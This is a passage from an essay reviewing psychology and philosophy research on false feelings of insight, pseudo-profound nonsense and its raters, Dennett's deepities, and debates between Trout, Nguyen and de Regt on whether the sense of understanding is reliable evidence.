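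This time, the randomly assigned groups differed. In the first sample, people with anagrams rated the claims 6.62 on average, and people without them 5.75. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved no anagrams or never had an aha, which left 443 people in the anagram group and 807 in the other. In a further experiment, the tasks were more alike, so exclusions removed similar numbers from each group. People who solved the anagram as part of the claim gave an average rating of 6.94, while those who rated the claims before solving anything averaged between 5.9 and 6.0.

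Another group in that experiment solved the anagram on its own, waited ten seconds and only then saw the claim. Their average was 5.98, so the effect disappeared. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the effect requires the aha and the claim to coincide. If so, people who rate a text immediately after reading it are more exposed to the effect than people who wait. But this group also never used the word to complete the claim, and the delay may have mattered less than the anagram being unrelated to the sentence.

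Repetition is another possible cause, since people in the anagram group read each claim once with a scrambled word and again when it was complete. But in the 2018 thesis, one group looked at each claim with a word missing for 15 seconds before the word appeared, and their ratings were no higher than those of people who saw the whole claim at once.

It is less certain that the aha itself raised belief. In the last experiment, even the claims without a reported aha averaged 6.60 in the anagram group, well above the ratings from people who had solved no anagrams. Solving a word within a claim seems to make the claim more believable, with or without an aha. Participants also reported their ahas after rating the claims, so believing a claim could have made them more likely to report one. Laukkonen and colleagues found that ahas were about equally common when the anagrams were separate from the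 ratings, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Insights that are wrong

The anagram solutions in those experiments were correct, and only the claims were doubtful. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) developed a method, now known as the False Insight Anagram Task, for producing aha moments about wrong solutions.

In one item, participants study ten words to do with gardening, including "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". They then see some anagrams, one of which scrambles ENDANGER to look like GARDENER. It might appear as GADNEREN. With gardening in mind, many people see GARDENER at once, but that word needs two Rs and one N, and the anagram has one R and two Ns.

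In the first experiment, 150 students reported an aha for a wrong answer on 37% of these misleading anagrams. The rate was 7% to 9% for the other anagrams, which were scrambled versions of listed words, related words or random words. The students had no time limit, so they could have counted the letters before answering.

A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the list and the arrangement separately. With both the related list and the misleading arrangement, the false-insight rate was 24%, compared with 2% for the other anagrams. It was 12% with the related list and a random arrangement, and 7% to 9% with an unrelated list. False insights were most common when the idea was already in people's minds and what they saw resembled it.

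False insights felt slightly weaker than correct ones, averaging 5.81 against 6.12 out of 10 for strength in the first experiment and 5.43 against 6.06 in the second. Individual ratings varied by about two points around each average, so these differences are too small to help much in judging whether a particular insight is correct.

Knowing about the trick gives little protection. In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) tested 255 people on the same task after warning some of them. A simple warning did not reduce false insights, and a detailed explanation of how the task would deceive them reduced false insights only slightly. This is a little surprising, because anyone can find the mistake by counting the letters, an easy check that has no equivalent for most essays. Perhaps a warning makes people doubt their answers in general, but the aha makes them feel that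 this particular answer needs no checking.

### From anagrams to essays

An essay usually gives readers its conclusions, whereas someone who unscrambles a word has worked out the answer. In the 2018 thesis, seeing the answer was not enough to raise belief in a claim. For anagrams that most people failed, the computer usually had to supply the word, and the ratings were no higher than in the other groups. Taken at face value, this is evidence against applying the anagram results to ordinary reading.

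People also have ahas about answers they are given. In *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, participants reported an aha for 76% of the riddles they solved correctly and for 57% of those they had to be shown the answer to. *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning* reports that solving a problem and having an aha each independently made people feel better, so the pleasure of an aha does not depend on pride in having solved something. Psychologists still disagree about how similar ahas about solved problems are to ahas about answers people are shown. *How Difficult Was It?* argues that they are partly the same.

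Very few recent studies examine insight caused by reading, and the closest ones use riddles. *The Memory Superiority Effect of Induced Insight in Semantic Versus Perceptual Levels* (2026) gives people riddles with their answers and compares pairs that fit with pairs that don't. This is closer to reading an explanation than solving a riddle is, because the reader only has to see why the answer works. But the study measures how well people remember the pairs. None of the experiments described here gave people an essay or an argument, recorded whether it produced an aha, and then measured whether the aha made them believe the text more than it deserved.

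Such an experiment would be harder to interpret than the anagram studies. An aha about an anagram has no bearing on whether free will is an illusion, so any effect it has on that belief is a mistake. But a reader's aha about an argument may come from seeing that the argument is good. Laukkonen and colleagues plausibly expect a relevant aha to have more influence than an irrelevant one, but some of the extra influence would be justified.

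The anagram results apply most directly to writing that leaves the last step to the reader. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, cites advertisements on buses and underground trains that contain a small riddle or take a moment to "get". Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a more serious example, the QAnon conspiracy theory, though they did not test it. Its anonymous source posted vague clues and left followers to find the pattern in the news. Followers who found one had solved something, much like the students who saw GARDENER, but they couldn't check their answer by counting letters. Someone who develops a theory in conversation with a chatbot may be in a similar position.

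## Pseudo-profound bullshit and the people who find it deep

In the puzzle experiments, researchers could check each insight against a correct answer. Other psychologists have studied why some people find depth in sentences with nothing to check, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". They call these sentences pseudo-profound bullshit, using "bullshit" as a technical term taken from philosophers who disagree about what it means.

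### Two definitions of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, defines bullshit by the speaker's attitude to the truth. Liars have to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true and hide this from their audience. Frankfurt illustrates this with a story from Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in the 1930s. After an operation on her tonsils, she told him that she felt like a run-over dog. He answered in disgust that she didn't know how a run-over dog feels. As Frankfurt interprets the story, Wittgenstein objected that she wasn't even trying to get it right, not that she was lying or mistaken.

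Bullshit in this sense can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still fake because of where it came from.

G. A. Cohen replies in *Deeper into Bullshit* that Frankfurt describes only one kind of bullshit. Cohen was interested in another kind, which he found in academic writing, where the fault lies in the text itself. The text is unclear, and nobody can make it clear without producing something that no longer resembles what the author wrote.

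Frankfurt's and Cohen's definitions classify some cases differently. If a student sincerely believes an obscure passage and repeats it, Cohen would call it bullshit, but Frankfurt would not, because the student cares about the truth. A car salesman who quotes a fuel consumption figure he has never looked up is bullshitting by Frankfurt's definition, even if the figure happens to be right. Cohen would disagree, because the claim is clear and true. Cohen also calls a sentence by the philosopher Étienne Balibar, about "the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history", a paradigm of bullshit, although he knew Balibar to be an honest thinker.

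Cohen offers a test for unclear text, which he credits to Arthur Brown. The reader adds "not" to a sentence, or removes it, and checks whether the sentence becomes more or less plausible. Adding "not" to "Newborn babies require constant attention" turns a plainly true sentence into a plainly false one. But "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" seems equally plausible with or without "not", so it fails the test.

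The result depends on who applies the test. Most people would find "the electron has spin one-half" and its denial equally plausible, but a physicist would not. Readers who react the same way to a sentence and its denial have not understood the sentence, but it may still be meaningful. According to Prospect magazine, Frankfurt raised a related objection when he complained that Cohen refuses to define "clear". The article adds that a text may seem absurd at first because it is original or complex.

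Good poetry can also be impossible to make clear. Cohen therefore exempts texts that are suggestive enough to stimulate worthwhile thought.

Cohen quotes Michael Otsuka on how honest academics come to write this kind of bullshit. Many of them try to be profound, but they can see that their clear sentences aren't. If nobody can make a sentence clear, nobody can easily show that it isn't profound, so the writer can go on believing that it is.

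### How the researchers made and tested the sentences

Pennycook and colleagues took their random sentences from two websites. One shuffles words from Deepak Chopra's tweets into grammatical sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The other, Seb Pearce's New Age Bullshit Generator, does the same with a list of profound-sounding words that he compiled.

Participants read that the statements came from "relevant websites". They were asked to think about what each one might mean and then rate how profound it was, as 1 (not at all profound), 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly), 4 (definitely) or 5 (very profound). A person's score on the Bullshit Receptivity Scale is their average rating across all the nonsense items.

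The researchers ran four studies, the first with students at a Canadian university and the others with US residents recruited online. In two of the studies, they added motivational quotations in plain language, such as "A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence".

| Study | People | Random sentences | Chopra's tweets | Motivational quotations | Dull statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
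| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | | | |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | 2.77 | | |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 (with tweets) | (included at left) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | | 3.13 | |

The nonsense scored higher in the third study than in the fourth, perhaps because the third also included Chopra's tweets, which people in the second study rated above the random sentences. The dull statements may also have made the nonsense seem more profound by comparison.

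These averages probably overstate how impressed people were. Four of the five options describe some degree of profundity, and no option is "meaningless". A polite or puzzled participant who had just tried to work out what a sentence might mean could reasonably choose 2. The 27% of students in the first study whose average was above 3 are harder to explain this way.

### Who gives high ratings

Pennycook and colleagues also gave participants reasoning tests and questionnaires about their beliefs. The table shows how the scores correlated with ratings of the nonsense. Where there are two numbers, they come from two studies.

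| Measure | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | −.37, −.30 |
| Problems with tempting wrong answers | −.21 to −.34 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles | −.27 |
| Numeracy | −.13, −.25 |
| Trust in one's own intuition | .30 |
| Taking sentences such as "A rock lives for a long time" literally | .31, .45 |
| Paranormal belief | .35, .30 |
| Religious belief | .27, .27 |
| Belief in alternative medicine | .24 |
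| Belief in conspiracy theories | .17 |

These correlations are moderate at most. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.37 means that someone with an above-average vocabulary has about a 62% chance of giving the nonsense below-average ratings. The researchers suggest that people who know exactly what words mean are more likely to notice when the words don't fit together. However, people who said they enjoyed hard thinking did not give reliably lower ratings.

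Later studies mostly agree. In *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues combined 46 experiments and found the same links with reasoning, vocabulary, numeracy, intuition and belief. Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, reports that the experiments had more than 13,600 participants in total. Performance on problems with tempting wrong answers had the strongest negative correlation with the ratings. In a separate study, Clearer Thinking found a negative relation between the ratings and IQ.

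### Liking nonsense and liking everything

Some people may rate nonsense as profound because they fail to notice that it is empty, and others because they give high ratings to everything. We therefore need to separate receptivity, the tendency to rate empty statements as profound, from discrimination, the ability to rate meaningful statements higher than empty ones.

Suppose Anna gives the motivational quotations an average of 4.5 and the random sentences 3.5. Ben gives them 2.5 and 1.5, and Carla gives both 1.5. Anna is much more receptive than Ben, but they discriminate equally well, because both rate the quotations one point higher than the random sentences. Carla is as unreceptive as Ben but doesn't discriminate at all. If developers asked all three to choose the deeper of two texts, as they do when collecting data for a reward model, Anna's generosity would do no harm, but Carla's choices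 would be useless.

There is good evidence that some people rate all kinds of statements highly. In the third study, 22 of the 114 participants gave unusually high ratings to statements such as "Most people enjoy some sort of music". They also rated the nonsense higher than other participants did and scored worse on the reasoning problems. Sepúlveda‐Páez and colleagues likewise found that people who rate nonsense highly tend to rate motivational quotations and dull statements highly too.

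Pennycook and colleagues compare this with a demonstration that the psychologist Bertram Forer published in 1949. Forer gave his students a personality test and, a week later, what they believed were their individual results. They had all received the same 13 vague statements, mostly of the kind found in horoscopes, such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you". Every student accepted at least eight of them as accurate.

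To measure discrimination, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating of the nonsense from their average rating of the motivational quotations. Signal detection theory offers a more exact measure. The average gap was 0.33 points in the third study and 0.84 in the fourth. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 64% of people in the third study and 85% in the fourth rated the quotations higher than the nonsense. Most people could tell the two apart to some extent, even though they rated the nonsense too highly.

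The evidence that better reasoners discriminate better is mixed. The correlation between reasoning scores and the gap was .23 in the third study, but only .10 in the fourth, which is not clearly different from zero. The correlations rose to .31 and .19 when the researchers left out everyone who knew of Chopra, whose distinctive style may have affected the ratings of people familiar with it.

In the fourth study, belief in conspiracy theories correlated at .17 with ratings of both the nonsense and the quotations, but at only −.03 with the gap between them. Conspiracy believers rated both kinds of statement slightly higher but were no worse at telling them apart. People with paranormal beliefs did discriminate less well (r = −.21).

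Someone could score perfectly on this measure and still be unable to recognise truth. "A wet person does not fear the rain" has a meaning, but the researchers did not require evidence that it was true before including it.

### Can a random sentence be profound?

Pennycook and colleagues treat a high rating for a random sentence as an error. Craig Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objects that they assumed this because a computer had produced the sentences, without asking what readers got from them.

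Dalton tried one of the computer-generated sentences, "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", on a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than ten years. She found it interesting, and kept thinking about it after he told her that it came from a computer. He explains that in Buddhism "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and that contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He also points to Zen koans, such as the question about the sound of one hand clapping, which have led people to insights without making literal sense. A waterfall can move us although nobody composed it, so he sees no reason why a random sentence could not. He adds that such contemplation may take minutes or months, while rating a sentence takes a few seconds. He couldn't make sense of some of the sentences himself, including one about "the quantum soup itself".

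In *It's still bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) reply that they follow Frankfurt's definition, which depends on how a statement came about, so a statement is still bullshit even if a reader finds meaning in it. The researchers had expected people to find meaning in the sentences, since otherwise there would have been nothing to study.

They also use their data to answer Dalton. Good reasoners gave lower ratings, but they should have given higher ones if high ratings came from a talent for finding hidden meaning. The researchers then compared the five random sentences with the highest average ratings and the five with the lowest. They argue that Dalton's objection would affect their results only if the negative correlation between reasoning and ratings weakened or reversed for the sentences in which people most easily find meaning. The correlation was stronger for the five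 highest-rated sentences (−.36) than for the five lowest-rated (−.23).

That difference is weak evidence, because the researchers compared the two sets of sentences on nine measures and most of the correlations barely differed (for vocabulary, −.26 and −.25). The reply's definition is also a problem. If bullshit can be true, as the authors accept, then we cannot tell from a sentence's origin that someone who finds it profound is mistaken.

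Jonathan Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity*, proposes using Cohen's definition instead. Participants don't know that a sentence was randomly generated, so its origin cannot explain why they rate it as they do. Wilson thinks the scale measures whether people find profundity in statements that nobody can make clear. He suggests a link with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. A reader may similarly have a vague sense of understanding "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" and never try to put it in other words.

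Cohen's definition lets us call a high rating a mistake, but we have to check the sentences one by one. "Today, science tells us that the essence of nature is joy", one of the five lowest-rated sentences, is clear enough to be false, at least in its claim about science. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" may have a definite meaning for a Buddhist, who might well reject its negation. But Dalton himself could find no literal interpretation of the sentence about hidden meaning, and said that looking for one might be counterproductive.

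Dalton is probably right that a random sentence can set off a valuable train of thought, but the value then comes mainly from what the reader already knows. His friend used her years of Buddhist study to interpret a four-word sentence, but the sentence gave her no new evidence that wholeness quiets anything.

A different criticism concerns Chopra's tweets, which a person wrote. A critic quoted in *New frontiers in bullshitology* points out that philosophy is full of compressed sayings that make sense only in context, such as J. L. Austin's "Sentences are not as such either true or false". Someone who hasn't read Austin can't tell whether this is insightful or empty, and the same may be true of a tweet. The criticism has less force against the random sentences, which have no larger work to give them context.

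### When the author is famous

Readers are more willing to look for a hidden meaning if they respect the author. In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber described a "guru effect", in which an author's reputation makes obscure writing seem deep. Pennycook and colleagues quote his remark that readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". They may suppose that the meaning is too important to state plainly.

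It makes sense to spend longer on a difficult sentence by an author who is usually right than on one by a stranger. But readers are mistaken if they count their failure to understand it as further evidence that it is deep.

*Who said it?* (2020) describes two studies in which people rated statements on their own, with a famous author's name attached, or as part of a short story. Each person saw all three versions in the first study and only one in the second. Overall, a famous name made nonsense seem more profound, but its effect on meaningful quotations was inconsistent. We would expect this if people rely more on the source when the text gives them less information. When other researchers had people choose between quotations instead of rating them, a famous author's name didn't affect their choices.

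In *Hidden wisdom or pseudo-profound bullshit?*, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, with 571 people in total, comparing admired speakers such as the Dalai Lama with less admired ones such as Kim Kardashian. Participants searched harder for meaning in nonsense when it came from an admired speaker, but the speaker made no such difference for dull statements or motivational quotations. Participants also liked statements from admired speakers more and judged them more profound.

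In the second experiment, nonsense from an admired speaker also prompted what the researchers call wiser reasoning. This complicates the idea that people fall for nonsense because they do not stop to think. Some may think hard about what the speaker could have meant without considering that the statement might be meaningless.

The names that make a statement credible vary with the subject and the reader. Dolan (2024), in *The psychology of pseudo-profound bullshit*, reports that people found nonsense more credible when it came from a scientist than from a spiritual guru.

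### Scientific nonsense and overconfident readers

New Age vocabulary puts some readers off, so a low score on the original scale may partly reflect distaste for the style. Researchers have since written nonsense in other styles, and have given the original scale to language models. *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit* (Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar, 2020) introduced a scale of meaningless scientific statements, which participants judged for truth instead of profundity. Across three studies with 1,948 people, those who found the scientific nonsense truer also tended to find the New Age nonsense more profound. Receptivity to nonsense is therefore not limited to New Age vocabulary or to judgements of profundity.

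Producing bullshit does not seem to make people better at spotting it. *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports that people who often bullshit to impress or persuade others are more receptive to pseudo-profound nonsense, scientific nonsense and fake news. Perhaps they also mistake their own bullshit for insight, as Otsuka thinks some academics do.

People are also poor judges of how well they detect pseudo-profound nonsense. In research described by Dolan (2025) in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*, the worst detectors often believed they were better at it than others. Some of this pattern would appear even without any special blindness among poor detectors, because if everyone guessed that they were slightly above average, the worst would overestimate themselves the most. Either way,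 asking people whether they are good at spotting empty text is a bad way to choose raters.

### From ratings to actions

Nearly all of this research uses single sentences, and longer texts could be either easier or harder to judge. Readers of an essay have more chances to notice a contradiction or a missing reason. But sensible sentences around an empty one can also lead them to give it the benefit of the doubt. Cohen thinks many academics get away with bullshit because some of what they write is valuably suggestive, which leads readers to expect the same of the rest.

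Dolan's report on the meta-analysis notes that critics have questioned the reliability of the scale, and that most of the data come from the United States and Canada. The studies are therefore not well suited to testing Dalton's speculation that people who found the sentences profound may have had a more Eastern way of thinking, with more patience for paradox.

It is also unclear whether people act on what they rate as profound. Someone who rates a sentence as profound on a questionnaire may forget it a minute later. In the closest evidence, Dolan's 2024 article reports that receptivity to pseudo-profound bullshit correlates with believing in the benefits of essential oils and using them. But a general readiness to accept claims could explain the correlation, and some people may use the oils only because they like the smell.

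## What real depth would require

To say that a reader has mistaken an empty text for a deep one, we need some idea of what makes a text deep. Truth alone does not, since "Newborn babies require constant attention" is true and hardly anyone finds it profound. Four conditions seem plausible:

- The text is true.
- It explains much from little.
- It changes what its reader expects or can do.
- Its reader can restate it in plain words without losing the point.

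The idea of explaining much from little comes from the philosophy of science. As Trout (2002) describes in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Michael Friedman held that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher added that it does this by reusing the same patterns of argument. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, explains falling apples, the tides and the orbits of the planets.

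### Four hard cases

The table applies these conditions to an abandoned scientific theory, a platitude, the opening line of an Emily Dickinson poem, and a Zen koan, which is a question or story that Buddhist students meditate on.

| Text | True | Explains much from little | Changes what the reader expects or can do | Survives restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston theory | No | Yes | Yes, for chemists in 1770 | Yes |
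| "Everyone dies." | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes |
| "After great pain, a formal feeling comes" | Roughly | No | For some readers | In part |
| "What is the sound of one hand?" | Does not apply | No | Perhaps, after long practice | No |

In 1703, the German chemist Georg Stahl proposed that everything that burns contains a substance, phlogiston, which escapes into the air during burning. The theory also covered breathing and the way heated metals turn to powder. It explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar (the air can hold no more phlogiston), and it guided the chemists who first isolated hydrogen and oxygen. But metals gain weight when they turn to powder, and Antoine Lavoisier argued that this was because they absorb oxygen from the air. Phlogiston does not exist, but it still seems fair to call the theory deep, at least for chemists who could work with it and test it, though it would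 mislead anyone who only wanted to know why wood burns.

Explaining much from little is not enough to make an idea deep. A conspiracy theory can explain every item in the news by one hidden plot. Phlogiston theory held that metals release a substance when they burn, and chemists could challenge it by showing that the metals gained weight. A believer who treats missing evidence as proof of a cover-up has made it impossible for evidence to count against the plot in this way.

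A platitude can become important to a particular reader. The dying judge in Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* has known since his schooldays that all men are mortal, but has never quite applied it to himself. His illness, more than the sentence, makes him do so. A healthy reader who suddenly feels the weight of "Everyone dies" may also have learned something, but making a will or phoning their brother would be better evidence of that than the feeling.

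Put plainly, Dickinson's line says that people often go numb and stiff after severe suffering. This paraphrase keeps the claim but loses most of what readers value in the line. Elisabeth Camp's account of metaphor, which Nguyen describes in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), suggests why. Camp thinks metaphors are most useful for things we do not yet understand well enough to define. Someone who says that Robert's neurosis seems a lot like Liza's directs us to everything we know about Liza, without claiming to know which part of it matters. Dickinson's word "formal" may work similarly, by bringing to mind how people behave at a funeral. A reader who later recognises this stiffness in a bereaved friend has gained something the paraphrase might not have given them.

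The koan is the hardest case because a question cannot be true or false. Zen teachers traditionally reject clever answers, so even a good paraphrase would be irrelevant. A koan is better understood as an exercise. If anything about it is profound, it is the effect of months of practice on the student, and nobody can judge that from how mysterious the question feels.

A change in what the reader expects or can do comes closest to covering all these cases. The change has to be for the better, because a wrong train time also changes what a traveller expects. So if readers are going to rely on a text's claims, those claims have to be at least approximately true. Restating a text is mainly a way to find out what it claims, rather than a part of depth, and it works badly on poems.

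### Deepities

Some sentences seem deep because the reader never settles on one meaning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such a sentence a deepity. In a passage from his book *Intuition Pumps*, which The Dish reprinted in *Stepping In Contemplative Bullshit* (2013), he explains that one reading of a deepity is true but trivial, while the other is false but would be earth-shaking if it were true. A careless listener notices that the first reading is true and that the second would be important, and concludes that the sentence is both.

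Dennett's example is "Love is just a word". It comes apart like this:

1. If the sentence is about the word, it is true. "Love" is an English word with four letters. The same sort of thing is true of "cheese", and nobody learns anything from it.
2. If the sentence is about love itself, it would mean that there is nothing in the world for the word to describe. That would overturn most people's view of their own lives, but it is false. A parent who has never heard the English word still gets up at night for a crying child.

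Putting quotation marks around "love" removes the apparent depth, because "'Love' is just a word" has only the trivial reading. Quillette's *Deepities and the Politics of Pseudo-Profundity* (2018) criticises the slogan "all politics is identity politics" on the same grounds. The slogan is trivially true if it means that everyone in politics belongs to some group. It could also mean that people care about nothing in politics except their group, which would matter a great deal if it were true, but it is false.

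We should be slow to call an ambiguous sentence a deepity, because it can have a third reading. Someone who says that love is just a word might mean that people use one word for several different feelings and then argue as if they were all talking about the same one. That claim is definite, quite possibly true, and might be useful to a couple in the middle of an argument. The fair response is to ask the speaker to put it another way.

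A deepity has two readings and depends on the reader not separating them, unlike a random sentence from the psychology experiments such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", which has no clear reading.

### The reversal test and Bohr's joke

In *Applause Lights* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes reversing a sentence as a quick test of whether it only invites approval. His example is "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI", which becomes "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI." Hardly anyone would say this, so the original probably tells the audience nothing new. Yudkowsky allows that such a sentence can reasonably introduce a topic or criticise an unbalanced proposal, but he objects to it when no specifics follow.

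Whether a statement's reversal sounds absurd depends on who hears it. A commenter on *Applause Lights* pointed out that people often do refuse to balance risks against opportunities, citing pacifists such as Gandhi, whom others admired for refusing to do so when it came to war.

Nonsense is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's test, because it passes. "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty" sounds no odder than the same sentence without "not". Cohen's test for unclarifiable text also involves adding "not", but it catches this sentence because it picks out sentences that people could as easily deny as assert, whereas Yudkowsky's picks out sentences that nobody would deny.

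A remark by the physicist Niels Bohr causes difficulty for both Yudkowsky's test and Cohen's. In 1949, Bohr recalled an old saying that he and the young physicists in Copenhagen used as a joke to comfort themselves when they were stuck. According to the saying, the opposite of a simple truth is plainly false, but the opposite of a "deep truth" also contains deep truth. If so, reversing a deep truth gives the same result as reversing nonsense, so both will pass Yudkowsky's test and may fail Cohen's.

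Physicists have had good reasons to say both that light is a wave and that it is a stream of particles. These claims seem to contradict each other until they are restated as experimental results. Light that passes through two narrow slits forms bright and dark bands, as waves would, and light that hits a metal plate knocks out electrons one at a time, as particles would. Both statements are true, and the depth is in the theory that predicts both results.

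Bohr's saying is close to a deepity. Read one way, it means that two claims can sound opposed and both be partly right, which is true but unsurprising. Read another way, it means that a claim and its exact denial can both be true, which would be astonishing but is false.

### Trout's case against the sense of understanding

People don't usually apply tests like these to an explanation. They accept it when it feels right. Trout argues that this is a mistake, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

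1. People accept an explanation, and stop looking for a better one, when it gives them a sense of understanding.
2. This is sensible only if the feeling goes with accurate explanations more than with inaccurate ones.
3. Throughout history, people have had the feeling about explanations that were false. The Roman physician Galen diagnosed melancholy as an excess of black bile, and the astronomer Ptolemy was sure that the earth lay at the centre of the universe.
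4. Much of the feeling comes from two biases, hindsight and overconfidence, which affect true and false explanations alike.
5. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that anyone has understood anything.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we could have predicted it. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher odds than they had to the things they believed had happened, and after three to six months 84% showed the bias. An explanation always comes after the event, so it can make the event seem obvious just by telling what happened in the right order.

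Trout describes a way to show this to a colleague who says an experimental finding was obvious all along, though he admits it is too rude to catch on. You tell the colleague the opposite of the real finding, wait for them to explain why it had to be so, and then correct yourself.

As evidence of overconfidence, Trout cites a 1977 study in which people answered questions about common causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time but were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

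These numbers support a weaker conclusion than Trout's. People were far too confident, but they were right more often when they felt surer, so the feeling carried some information. The puzzle studies found the same for aha moments. The historical examples are also selective, and Trout himself mentions that Darwin found natural selection a very satisfying explanation. Nobody has counted how many satisfying explanations turned out to be true, so we don't know how often the feeling misleads scientists.

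The argument still counts against treating the feeling of insight as enough. Trout thinks an explanation is good if it tends to lead to more accurate theories, and a whole community may need years to find out whether it does.

### Nguyen on clarity

Nguyen is more sympathetic to people who trust the feeling. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so we need some signal that we have thought about a matter enough. He suggests that confusion prompts us to keep thinking and a feeling of clarity prompts us to stop. The signal has to be rough, because we could be certain that we fully understood something only by finishing the investigation that the signal lets us skip.

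This makes clarity useful to manipulators. If they can make a set of ideas feel clear, people will stop examining it before they find the flaws. Nguyen works out how manipulators could do this by looking at what real understanding is like. When people come to understand something, scattered facts suddenly fit together. Afterwards, they can easily sort new cases, explain them and pass the explanation on. A manipulator can design a system of ideas to provide these experiences, and has an advantage over an honest theorist, who also has to get the facts right.

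His main example is the political world of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, in which malevolent forces fight the side of right. Followers can place any event on one side or the other. Limbaugh has also told them that hostile media will accuse him of lying, so when the accusation comes, it seems to confirm what he said. But critics would make the same accusation if he really were lying, so it gives his followers little reason to trust him more.

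This effect can arise without anyone intending it. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff entered students' test scores into a database as evidence of "learning outcomes". Good marks on a multiple-choice test then counted automatically towards the aims of the department and the university, and finally towards the university's core values, such as Community. Because everyone could see how the numbers fitted together, it was easy not to ask whether the students had learned to think. Nguyen adds that if institutions copy a measure because people find it satisfying, then satisfying people has become part of its function, whatever its designers intended.

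Nguyen presents the stopping signal as a plausible hypothesis that needs more research. He supports it partly with studies in which people more readily believed legible statements, but Aktepe and Heck later failed to find that effect. His theory also explains conspiracy theories, slogans and university paperwork with one simple idea, so it offers the same kind of pleasure he warns about.

Nguyen recommends becoming suspicious of ideas that "go down just a little too sweetly". It makes more sense to treat strong clarity as a reason to check an idea than to reject it, because a reader who distrusted every very clear idea would have distrusted Darwin's theory of evolution.

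### Intelligibility in science

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt thinks Trout's approach leaves out scientists' need for intelligible theories. In *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009), he argues that science cannot reach its aims without them. A review of his later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the argument. Science aims at correct explanations, and to construct one, scientists have to use a theory, which takes judgement and skill. They can do this only if the theory is intelligible to them.

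De Regt counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, which is an ability rather than a feeling. Suppose a gas consists of tiny particles flying about. If we squeeze it into half the space, the particles will hit the walls about twice as often, so the pressure should roughly double. Someone who can see this can also guess what heating the gas would do. A table of measured pressures might be more accurate, but it would not help them work out what to try next.

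In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt makes intelligibility the crucial condition and does not require the theory to be true, partly because scientists learn a good deal from idealised models they know to be false. He asks only that the explanation fit the observations and not contradict itself. The review objects that a just-so story, invented to fit what we already know, could meet these requirements. The objection is serious because de Regt also lets scientists differ in how strictly they apply the requirements.

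Trout and de Regt disagree less than they seem to, because Trout's target is the feeling of understanding, while de Regt defends understanding as an ability. In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout says that de Regt misread him as rejecting understanding altogether. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places the two at opposite ends of one spectrum, on which we identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. People may misjudge their own abilities, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that this includes scientists. But other people can test an ability, unlike a feeling, by asking for a prediction.

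### Epiphanies about value

Predictions help less with moral questions. Sophie Grace Chappell, a philosopher at the Open University, argues that people's knowledge of what matters has always depended on epiphanies. She defines an epiphany as an overwhelming and existentially significant manifestation of value, often sudden and surprising (University of Kent, *On epiphanies and 'dysepiphanies'*). It feeds the psyche, seems to come from outside, teaches us something new, takes us out of ourselves and demands a response.

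George Orwell's essay "A Hanging" describes what is plausibly a real insight. On the way to the gallows in a Burmese jail, the condemned man steps aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell realises what it means to kill a healthy, conscious person. He has learned no new fact and heard no argument, yet he seems to understand the hanging better than he did before. If so, we would lose some moral knowledge by always ignoring powerful feelings of insight.

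False epiphanies can feel the same as real ones. Nguyen quotes a flat-earther who told CNN that when you discover the truth, "you become empowered". That experience may well have been overwhelming, surprising and in need of a response. If Chappell's definition requires the experience to teach us something, it excludes this one, because nobody can learn that the earth is flat. But this does not help the person having the experience, who is sure that they have learned something. Nguyen points out that collapsing bridges reveal a bad theory of bridge-building, but moral mistakes have no such obvious sign.

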